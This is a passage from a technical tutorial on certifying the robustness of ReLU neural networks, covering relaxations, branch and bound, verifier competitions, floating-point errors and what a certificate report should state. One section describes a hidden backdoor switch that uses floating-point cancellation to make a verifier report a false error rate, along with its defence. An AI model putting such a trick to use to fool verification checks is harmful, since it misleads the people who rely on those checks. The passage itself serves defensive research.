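If n independent random trials produce no failures, the failure probability p is at most 1 − α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α, because for any larger p the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be below α. With 1,000 trials and no failures, p is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any network and any number of inputs, and requires no knowledge of the linear regions.

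On network B, the statement is informative and correct. A uniform random point in the disc of radius 1.5 has the wrong class with probability about 0.025%. A test with 1,000 points finds no failure 78% of the time, and the conclusion that p is at most 0.3% is then true. An adversarial example at distance 0.8007 doesn't contradict it, because random points rarely land in the strip. The guarantee suits applications where the changes are random, such as sensor noise, and the tester knows their distribution, but it doesn't protect against someone who looks for the strip.

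At 95% confidence for each of 10,000 test images, up to 500 of the statements could be wrong on average. Dividing the error probability α by 10,000 gives 95% confidence that all of them hold, but requires about four times as many samples per image.

Randomised smoothing turns such probabilities into worst-case certificates, but for a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the class that the original network predicts most often. If that class has a probability of at least q > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed prediction can't change within l_2 distance σΦ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For network B at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, q is above 0.99, which gives a radius of at least 1.16, whereas network B changes class at a distance of 0.8007. Both figures are correct because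 the thin strip has too little probability under the noise to change the smoothed prediction.

The table lists the approximations by the direction in which they can move the reported radius.

| Approximation | Direction of error | What may be claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the region that contains the input | Too small | Certified radius |
| Including patterns that no input produces | Too small | Certified radius |
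| Hyperplane distances instead of facet distances | Too small, or "unknown" | Certified radius |
| Relaxation that contains every true behaviour | Too small | Certified radius |
| Proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Too small | Certified radius |
| Stopping GeoCert early | Too small | Certified radius |
| Exact partition on a slice | Too large | Upper bound on the true radius, or an exact answer for changes within the slice |
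| Partition from sampled patterns | Can be too large | Estimate only |
| Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients (CLEVER) | Either way | Estimate only |
| Random trials without a failure | No radius reported | Limit on the failure probability under the stated noise, with stated confidence |

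## Bounding many regions at once instead of listing them

A certificate for radius r must cover every linear region that meets the ball, but it doesn't need a separate calculation for each. Under the covering rule, one lower bound on the margin is enough for a group of regions if it holds in all of them. Verifiers for large networks therefore start with the entire ball as a single group and divide it only where the bound is too weak.

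### Triangles in place of ReLUs

The first bound comes from a relaxation of each ReLU.

1. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation z of every ReLU over the ball.
2. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on throughout the ball, so replace it with z. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout, so replace it with 0.
3. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. Let its output y take any value that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
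4. Find the smallest margin that these conditions allow. For an l_∞ ball this is a linear programme.

The three inequalities in step 3 describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU runs along its two lower sides. Every real behaviour of the network therefore satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the smallest relaxed margin can't exceed the smallest true margin.

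For network A at (0, 0) with l_∞ radius 1.2, the three pre-activations range over [2.8, 5.2], [−2.2, 0.2] and [−3.2, −0.8]. The first ReLU is on, the third is off and only the second is unstable. The upper side of its triangle is y ≤ (x₁ + 1.2)/12, so the margin is at least

2 − 0.5x₁ − 2.5(x₁ + 1.2)/12 = 1.75 − 0.708x₁.

The smallest value of this expression on the square is 0.9, at x₁ = 1.2, so the class can't change. The ball meets the centre and right regions, and this one calculation covers both.

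The bound of 0.9 is also the true minimum. Each ReLU in network A depends on one coordinate and has a negative output weight, so the relaxed margin is smallest at a corner of the square. At that corner, the upper side of each triangle meets the graph of the ReLU, so the relaxed margin equals the true margin.

Large networks have too many ReLUs for a linear programme per image, so fast verifiers use linear bound propagation. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, set out the steps of CROWN, a widely used version. It bounds each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one above and one below. Starting from the margin, it works back through the layers and substitutes the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is negative and the lower line where it is positive. The result is one affine function w·x + c that never exceeds the margin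 on the ball. Its minimum over an l_p ball of radius r around u is

w·u + c − r‖w‖_q,

where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. The method therefore handles l_1, l_2 and l_∞ balls equally easily.

The lower line can be y ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice of α affects how tight the bound is. Suppose the second output weight of network A is +2.5 instead of −2.5. At radius 1.2, CROWN's usual slope, u/(u − l) = 1/12, gives a lower bound of 1.44, while α = 0.2 gives 1.5, the exact minimum. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent. Tuning can't make the proof unsound, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound.

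### When the triangles are too loose

A network whose ReLUs each combine both inputs is harder to bound. Network C has the margin

k(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its two ReLU lines are the diagonals through (0, 0), and they divide the plane into four regions. On the l_∞ ball of radius 1, the two ReLU outputs add up to at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. Each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxations allow outputs of up to (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These upper bounds add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3 on the ball, so the relaxed lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which is too low to certify robustness.

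The relaxation can certify network C only up to an l_∞ radius of 0.83, while the true radius is 1.25. The relaxation still improves on the single-region certificate, whose radius is zero because (0, 0) lies on both ReLU lines.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens a weak bound by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an unstable ReLU and treats the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. In each case that ReLU is linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation, and the extra condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 can tighten the bounds on other ReLUs. A case is finished if its bound is positive, and otherwise it is split again.

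On network C at radius 1, the search goes as follows.

| Group | Regions in the group | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 4 | −0.5 |
| First ReLU off | 2 | 0.5 |
| First ReLU on | 2 | −0.5 |
| First on, second on | 1 | 0.5 |
| First on, second off | 1 | 0.5 |

The proof ends with three groups instead of four regions, because the two regions with the first ReLU off never need separating. The groups form a coarse partition of the ball, and every boundary between them is also a boundary between linear regions. If the search splits every unstable ReLU, the remaining groups are the linear regions that meet the ball, plus some activation patterns that no input produces. The network is affine on each region, so the bound from the linear programme is exact there. Branch and bound is therefore complete, but in the worst case it must check as many cases as a method that lists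 regions.

The saving depends on how early the bounds become positive. The β technique in α,β-CROWN includes the conditions from earlier splits in linear bound propagation, so a graphics processor can bound many groups at once without a general-purpose solver. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it refutes a combination of ReLU states, it records the conflict and avoids the same combination elsewhere in the search.

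### The mixed-integer encoding

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choices as variables. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the constraints force y = z and z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. If a = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is off. Stable ReLUs need no 0-or-1 variable. For network A at radius 1.2, the programme has one such variable, with u = 0.2 and l = −2.2. Its two values correspond to the right and centre regions.

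If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y is u(z − l)/(u − l), where the last two conditions meet. This is the upper side of the triangle. The solver starts with this relaxation and branches on the variables, so it performs branch and bound on ReLU states, using linear programmes to compute the bounds.

Tight bounds l and u matter more than fast branching. The verifier first computes them by interval arithmetic, then solves a linear programme only for ReLUs that still appear unstable. On a convolutional MNIST network trained for provable robustness, with an l_∞ radius of 0.1, verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average, nearly all of it spent computing the bounds. For at least half of the images, the search explored no cases. When the verifier computed l and u over all valid images instead of only those in the ball, the average number of cases rose from 1.9 to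 650 and the time to 58 seconds.

With these techniques, the verifier handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. It also found the first exact error rate of an MNIST classifier under l_∞ changes of up to 0.1, with an adversarial example for 4.38% of test images and a proof that none exists for the rest. Most ReLUs in these networks are stable in a small ball, so the solver had to consider both the active and inactive states for only a minority of them.

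### Splitting the input set

A verifier can also split the ball into parts and relax the network on each one. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that the worst bound over the parts is valid for the whole ball. For one hidden layer, it also proves that this bound is never looser than the bound without splitting, and that the error shrinks to zero as the parts become smaller.

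The parts don't need to be very small if the input set is cut along the hyperplanes of all first-layer ReLUs, because then none of these ReLUs changes state within a part. With one hidden layer, the relaxation is then exact and the parts are the linear regions. On network C, the hyperplanes are the two diagonals of the square, which cut it into four triangles. The bound is 2.5 on the left triangle, where both ReLUs are off, and 0.5 on the other three. Cutting the square into four smaller squares instead gives a bound of exactly 0, which isn't enough for a certificate.

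N hyperplanes can produce up to 2ᴺ parts, so Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, look for the best single cut. They prove that finding the two-part cut with the smallest actual error is NP-hard, so their rule minimises the worst-case error instead. The upper side of a ReLU's triangle is farthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). A ReLU can loosen the bound by at most this gap times the size of its output weight. The rule cuts along the hyperplane of the ReLU for which this product is largest.

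The cut that most reduces the worst-case error may not be the one that most improves the actual bound. On network C, each ReLU has a gap of 1, so the worst-case error is 2. A cut along either diagonal halves this error but leaves the actual bound at −0.5. A cut along x₁ = 0 reduces the error only to 1.33 but improves the bound to −0.17. Diagonal cuts improve the bound only after both have been made.

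Anderson and colleagues certified small classifiers of iris flowers that the relaxation could not certify without a cut. The 2021 paper also splits inputs for semidefinite relaxations, which are tighter than triangle relaxations but need much more computation. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later ReLUs bend, so a single flat cut of the input generally can't fix a later ReLU's state. This is one reason verifiers usually split the input when it has few dimensions and split ReLU states when it has many.

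### Refining regions only on demand

*Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that builds the partition only where a query needs it. The method keeps a list of cells, each an intersection of half-spaces, with a lower and upper bound on the queried quantity in each cell. For robustness, that quantity is the margin.

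1. Start with the whole ball as one cell.
2. Take the cell with the widest gap between its bounds.
3. If the lower bound is at least zero, store the cell as proven. If the upper bound is negative, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, add the hyperplane of a ReLU whose state isn't fixed in the cell, split the cell along it and return to step 2.

The search returns "unknown" if it uses up its budget of splits or hyperplanes. The bounds are valid at every stage and exact in any cell where the network is affine. After s splits there are at most s + 1 active cells, however many regions the whole network has.

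This is branch and bound with explicit cells. It adds a shared store of hyperplanes and local formulas, which later queries about gradients or Lipschitz constants can reuse. Its basic bounds are weaker than the triangles because the method bounds each term of a sum separately. On network C they start at 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, compared with −0.5 for the triangles, but the search still ends with the same three groups. The method can also use tighter bounds from a solver.

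The published procedure has a gap in step 3. For network A at radius 1.6, the margin in the right region ranges from −0.3 to 1.5. The region contains adversarial examples, but neither test applies because the upper bound is positive and no ReLU is left to split. Evaluating the network at the point with the smallest margin would find an adversarial example, and a working implementation presumably does this.

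The experiments that Duan and colleagues highlight test the local formulas more than the verifier. After refinement, the formulas matched the network's outputs to machine precision. A simple one-step attack succeeded on all 50 inputs with the highest local Lipschitz constants and on 14% of the 50 with the lowest. Other experiments tested shifted images and graph networks. These results support the formulas and suggest that the local Lipschitz constant predicts vulnerability to that attack. None of the experiments compares certified radii or speed with those of an established verifier, so the claim that work grows only with the number of cells visited is still a theoretical result.

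### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, gives each tool cloud hardware of equal cost and a time limit for every question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The competition grew to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026.

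In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. Ladner and colleagues attribute the best results to linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors within branch and bound.

The entrant SuperSimple runs an attack and then CROWN with tuned slopes, but never splits. It found 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. Splitting accounts for some of this difference, but so does the choice of questions, since the designers of some benchmarks removed those that plain CROWN could answer.

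The tool nnenum, which also competed, enumerates regions. It sends the input set through the network layer by layer and can split it wherever a ReLU is unstable, so that every final piece comes from one linear region. It tries coarser approximations first. The table compares nnenum with the winner on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | α,β-CROWN solved | nnenum solved | Proofs (α,β-CROWN / nnenum) |
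|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 100% | 98.4% | 139 / 139 |
| Collins RUL (life of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 100% | 100% | 45 / 45 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 100% | 25.0% | 6 / 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 95.2% | 4.8% | 8 / 0 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784–3,072 | 0.6–1.1 million | 84.4% | 12.2% | 25 / 21 |
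| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 80.0% | not entered | 127 / – |

On the first two benchmarks, nnenum proved as many properties as the winner. On CORA, it fell behind mostly because it found only 1 counterexample, while α,β-CROWN found 127. The two were close on proofs, which are what matter for certificates, with 21 for nnenum and 25 for α,β-CROWN. nnenum came eleventh overall, partly because it entered only about half of the benchmarks and was penalized for 58 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. It also ran without a graphics processor.

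NNV, which came fifth, likewise falls back on exact enumeration when its approximations fail. GeoCert, LayerCert and FGP, which search outward from the input, did not take part. A method that enumerates regions can therefore compete on some small networks, but the overall leaders bound groups of regions at once.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, although some of the VGG16 queries allow only one pixel to change. The robustness benchmarks use l_∞ balls or other boxes, so the results give no ranking for l_2, even though linear bound propagation supports it.

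Image classifiers remain difficult to verify even after training designed to make them certifiable. Before the competition, the designer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained this way, with 10,000 test images per network and 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%.

The share of undecided images is large enough to affect comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10 at l_∞ radius 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% of images for a standard-width network and left 6.6% undecided. For a wider network, it certified 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

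### Choosing a method

Bounding with branch and bound is the best default for a yes-or-no answer at a fixed l_∞ radius. It leads the competition on networks with thousands to millions of parameters, and it stops as soon as every group has a positive bound. Input splitting or enumeration is also practical when the network has only a few inputs, as the ACAS Xu results show.

Region search suits questions about distance on small networks. GeoCert is useful when the time available is uncertain, because it still gives a certified radius if stopped early. If there is time to finish, mixed-integer programming may be better, since it was faster in Jordan and colleagues' tests.

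The case for region search is strongest in the l_2 norm, where FGP was thousands of times faster than mixed-integer programming on an MNIST network with 60 ReLUs. But FGP often runs out of time on networks twice that size unless training has enlarged the regions. These comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show whether FGP is faster than current verifiers that run on graphics processors. For l_2 questions about larger networks, linear bound propagation is the practical starting point, though its bound may be too loose to certify a robust input.

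## Checking a certificate before relying on it

The proofs behind GeoCert, FGP and branch and bound assume exact real numbers, but both the verifiers and the networks use rounded ones. A correct proof can also establish a different property from the one the user has in mind. It is therefore worth checking the arithmetic, the region search, the property being proved and the solver's behaviour separately, then searching for adversarial examples that contradict the certificate.

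### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can change the total. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

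Rounding can misplace a region boundary. Suppose the second ReLU of network A computes x₁ − 1 by adding 100,000,000 to x₁ and then adding a bias of −100,000,001. Single-precision numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the computer stores the bias as −100,000,000.

- In exact arithmetic, the ReLU switches at x₁ = 1.
- When the network runs in single precision, adding any x₁ between −4 and 4 leaves 100,000,000 unchanged, so the ReLU outputs 0 on that whole range.
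- A verifier that works out the region's inequality in single precision combines the two constants into 0 and puts the boundary at x₁ = 0.

An analysis of the single-precision run could correctly certify an l_2 radius of 3 at (0, 0). But if the deployed network uses double precision, its predicted class changes at a distance of about 1.5 from that point.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such errors also affect ordinary trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier, on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just declared it robust, found an input in the surrounding l_∞ ball with nearly the lowest margin, and added tiny random changes to that input. They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases (26%), they found an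 adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. Because they had dimmed the images to the edge of robustness, this rate doesn't estimate how often certificates fail on ordinary images.

A looser method leaves a wider margin for rounding error. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard still built a network for which CROWN gave a false certificate, because CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always on, and computing with the merged weights rounds differently from computing the layers separately.

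A malicious designer can cause a much larger error. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a hidden switch to the MNIST network for which MIPVerify had found an error rate of 4.38% at l_∞ radius 0.1. The switch shifts the network's answer to the next digit when the top left pixel exceeds 0.05. It depends on a sum of the form ω − ω + 1 with ω = 10¹⁷, which equals 1 if the computer adds the 1 last and 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first. MIPVerify again reported 4.38%, although the true error rate was 100%.

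Their defence randomly changes every weight by up to a billionth of its size, so that the two large terms no longer cancel. The network's accuracy stayed the same. The change permanently turns off the backdoor in about half of the altered networks. In one altered network where the backdoor still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

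*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 arguing that a verifier can be sound for a network in real arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. The same weights may run on several kinds of hardware that add numbers in different orders, and a designer could make the network misbehave on only one of them.

### What reliable arithmetic costs

Outward rounding rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. In the example with the large constants, an l_2 ball of radius 1.4 gives the second ReLU a single-precision range of [−16, 8] instead of [−2.4, 0.4], which is too wide for a certificate. Rounding widens the range far less when the numbers have ordinary sizes.

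A certificate covers the deployed network only if the bounds also allow for rounding in that network's operations. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip would then invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They also reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, because the verifier's error could exceed the difference.

Floating-point weights are fractions, so a program can also calculate with them exactly. Running a whole mixed-integer search this way is probably too slow for large networks, but checking a finished proof can take much less work. For network A at radius 1.4, the proof needs the margin in the right region to be at least 0.3. This follows from

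4.5 − 3x₁ = 0.3 + 3(1.4 − x₁),

because x₁ is at most 1.4 in the ball. A linear-programming solver can supply multipliers like the 3 in front of the bracket, and a short program can then check the identity in fractions without trusting the solver. The result still applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which Jia and Rinard found in no deep-learning library.

Another option is to quantise the network, which means restricting its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each output to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error completely. Quantising changes the network, though, and researchers know less about training quantised networks to be robust.

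TorchLean uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An outside verifier supplies the bounds, and Lean recomputes or checks them against a formal definition of the network. For a linear classifier of small digit images, this took 0.032 milliseconds per image and certified 318 of 360 images. On 30 MNIST questions for a larger network, the best method checked in Lean proved 6, while α-CROWN proved 13 without the check. That test used ordinary floating point, so it apparently relied on unverified arithmetic.

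TorchLean can also reproduce single-precision arithmetic bit by bit. In a controller-design task, one step took about 1,212 seconds this way and 0.015 seconds in the usual software. The proof does not cover code that runs on graphics processors.

### Boundaries that coincide

GeoCert enters the next region by flipping one ReLU. This rule depends on a result that Jordan and colleagues prove only for weights in general position, which rules out coinciding boundaries.

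Replacing the second ReLU of network A with two identical copies, each with output weight −1.25, gives an example without general position. The margin is the same everywhere, so the true radius at (0, 0) is still 1.5. Both copies are off where x₁ < 1 and on where x₁ > 1. For one to be on and the other off, x₁ − 1 must be both at least 0 and at most 0, so this pattern exists only on the line x₁ = 1. Its region has no interior and lies between the centre and right regions.

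A search that flips one copy reaches this flat pattern. If the program discards patterns without an interior, it never enters the right-hand region. GeoCert would continue to the top region at distance 2, fail to cross x₁ = 1 there too, and return the decision facet whose nearest point is (1, 3.5). It would report a radius of 3.64, more than twice the true radius.

One solution is to keep the flat pattern, which has no interior, and flip the other copy of the ReLU next. FGP does this automatically because it never checks whether a pattern has an interior. However, ten identical ReLUs have 1,022 mixed patterns, in which some are on and others are off. Hyperlyve avoids visiting these by flipping all coinciding ReLUs together.

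Two boundaries coincide when the coefficients and constant of one are a multiple of the other's. The multiple can be negative, as with ReLU(1 − x₁), which turns off where ReLU(x₁ − 1) turns on. The comparison must be exact, because treating two boundaries 0.001 apart as one would skip a real region, such as half of the strip in network B.

Even an exact comparison can miss a ReLU in a deeper layer. If the deeper ReLU has no bias and its only input is ReLU(x₁ − 1), its pre-activation is zero throughout the centre region. It therefore has no boundary there to compare, but it turns on as soon as x₁ passes 1.

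A more general approach is to choose a point inside the facet, step slightly across it and run the network there to obtain the new pattern. If the point on the facet also satisfies the new pattern's inequalities, the step hasn't skipped a thin region. Jordan and colleagues proved, without assuming general position, that regions with an interior meet face to face, so this approach also works for degenerate networks.

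Ordinary training rarely produces exact duplicates. They are more likely in networks with hand-set or copied weights, and probably in quantised networks, whose weights take fewer values.

### The question the certificate answers

A certified radius means little without its norm, but several other details can matter just as much. One is which class the network must predict throughout the ball. Jia and Rinard require the class it gives the original input, while Zombori and colleagues require the correct class, so a misclassified image fails their test even at radius zero.

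The certified radius also depends on which inputs are valid. If network A accepts only inputs with x₁ ≤ 1.2, the tie at (1.5, 0) is excluded and the nearest valid tie is (1.2, 2.9), so the l_2 radius at (0, 0) rises from 1.5 to 3.14. A certificate computed without limits still holds when limits apply, because it covers all the valid inputs within its radius. A certificate computed only for pixel values between 0 and 1 may fail if the deployed software accepts values outside that range.

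Preprocessing changes the units of the radius. Suppose the software divides one raw sensor reading by 0.25 to get x₁ and another by 0.5 to get x₂. A certified l_2 radius of 1.4 for network A then guarantees a radius of only 0.35 in the raw readings, because a change of 0.35 in the first reading changes x₁ by 1.4.

The verified network may also differ from the one in use. George and colleagues warn that some export tools record only the operations that ran on one example input, so they can miss other branches of the program. The two networks can also differ if they pad image edges differently or if one was left in training mode. Comparing the outputs of the original and exported networks on many inputs would reveal large mismatches but can't prove that the networks are the same.

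Ties matter when the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. At (1.5, 0), both classes in network A score equally, and the software may return either. The safe convention is to count a tie as a failure. Network A is then robust to all changes shorter than 1.5, but not to every change of length exactly 1.5.

### Solver tolerances and timeouts

Optimisation solvers allow small violations of their constraints, often around one millionth. Region searches may also discard regions below a set size. Each half of the strip in network B is 0.001 wide, so the largest ball that fits inside either half has radius 0.0005. A search that discards regions whose largest ball has a radius below 0.001 would miss the strip and return 1.5 instead of 0.8007. The report should therefore give these tolerances, and an exact check should confirm that any region the search rejected as empty is in fact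 empty.

A solver error doesn't show that a facet is missing. When the programme for a facet fails, GeoCert can safely use the hyperplane distance instead, as FGP does.

When a mixed-integer solver stops early, only its proven lower bound on the margin supports a certificate, not the smallest margin it has found. If a solver times out on network A at radius 1.4 after finding a smallest margin of 0.31 and proving a lower bound of −0.05, it has not proved that the ball is robust, even though it is.

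Timeouts should count as uncertified and stay in the denominator of any reported percentage. For the standard-width CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition, dropping the 6.6% of images left undecided would raise the certified share from 66.0% to 70.7%, even though no more images had been certified.

### An attack inside the certified ball

An attack can expose a false certificate, whatever the cause of the error. It should run on the deployed software and hardware, since an attack on the verifier's copy of the network may miss differences in rounding or preprocessing. The lowest-margin input the verifier found is a good starting point, and Jia and Rinard started from such an input. For network A at radius 1.6, this input is (1.6, 0), which immediately refutes the claim.

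The adversarial example must lie inside the ball. Jia and Rinard checked the pixel limits and the distance in both single and double precision, so that rounding couldn't make an input just outside the ball appear inside it. An example that passes these checks refutes the certificate for the deployed network.

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. In the network with the backdoor, the top left pixel is off in every MNIST test image, so ordinary testing would never reveal the backdoor. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out a similar weakness in standard verification benchmarks, where nobody knows whether a claim of robustness is correct if no tool finds a counterexample. The paper proposes a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, so that a verifier that reports "robust" is known to be wrong. Network B can serve as a small test of this kind, because any tool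 that certifies more than 0.8007 at (0, 0) has made an error.

### What to report

The next table lists what a report of a partition-based certificate should state, with entries for network A. The entries use radius 1.4 instead of the exact 1.5, which leaves a margin of at least 0.3 to allow for rounding.

| Item | Entry for network A |
|---|---|
| Network and arithmetic | Formula for g in exact arithmetic; rounding in double precision changes g by less than 10⁻¹⁴ in this ball |
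| Input | (0, 0), with margin 2 |
| Claim | The predicted class stays the same; no claim that it is correct |
| Allowed changes | l_2 norm of at most 1.4 |
| Input limits and preprocessing | None |
| Ties | Count as failures |
| Method | Search across facets of the exact partition |
| Regions and lower bounds on the margin | Centre 1.5, right 0.3 |
| Why these regions cover the ball | The nearest facet leading to any other region is at distance 2 |
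| Coinciding boundaries | None |
| Solver, tolerances and timeouts | No solver; hand calculation in fractions |
| Attack | Lowest margin found is 0.3, at (1.4, 0); no adversarial example |
| Result | Certified radius 1.4; the pointwise robustness is 1.5, with a tie at (1.5, 0) |
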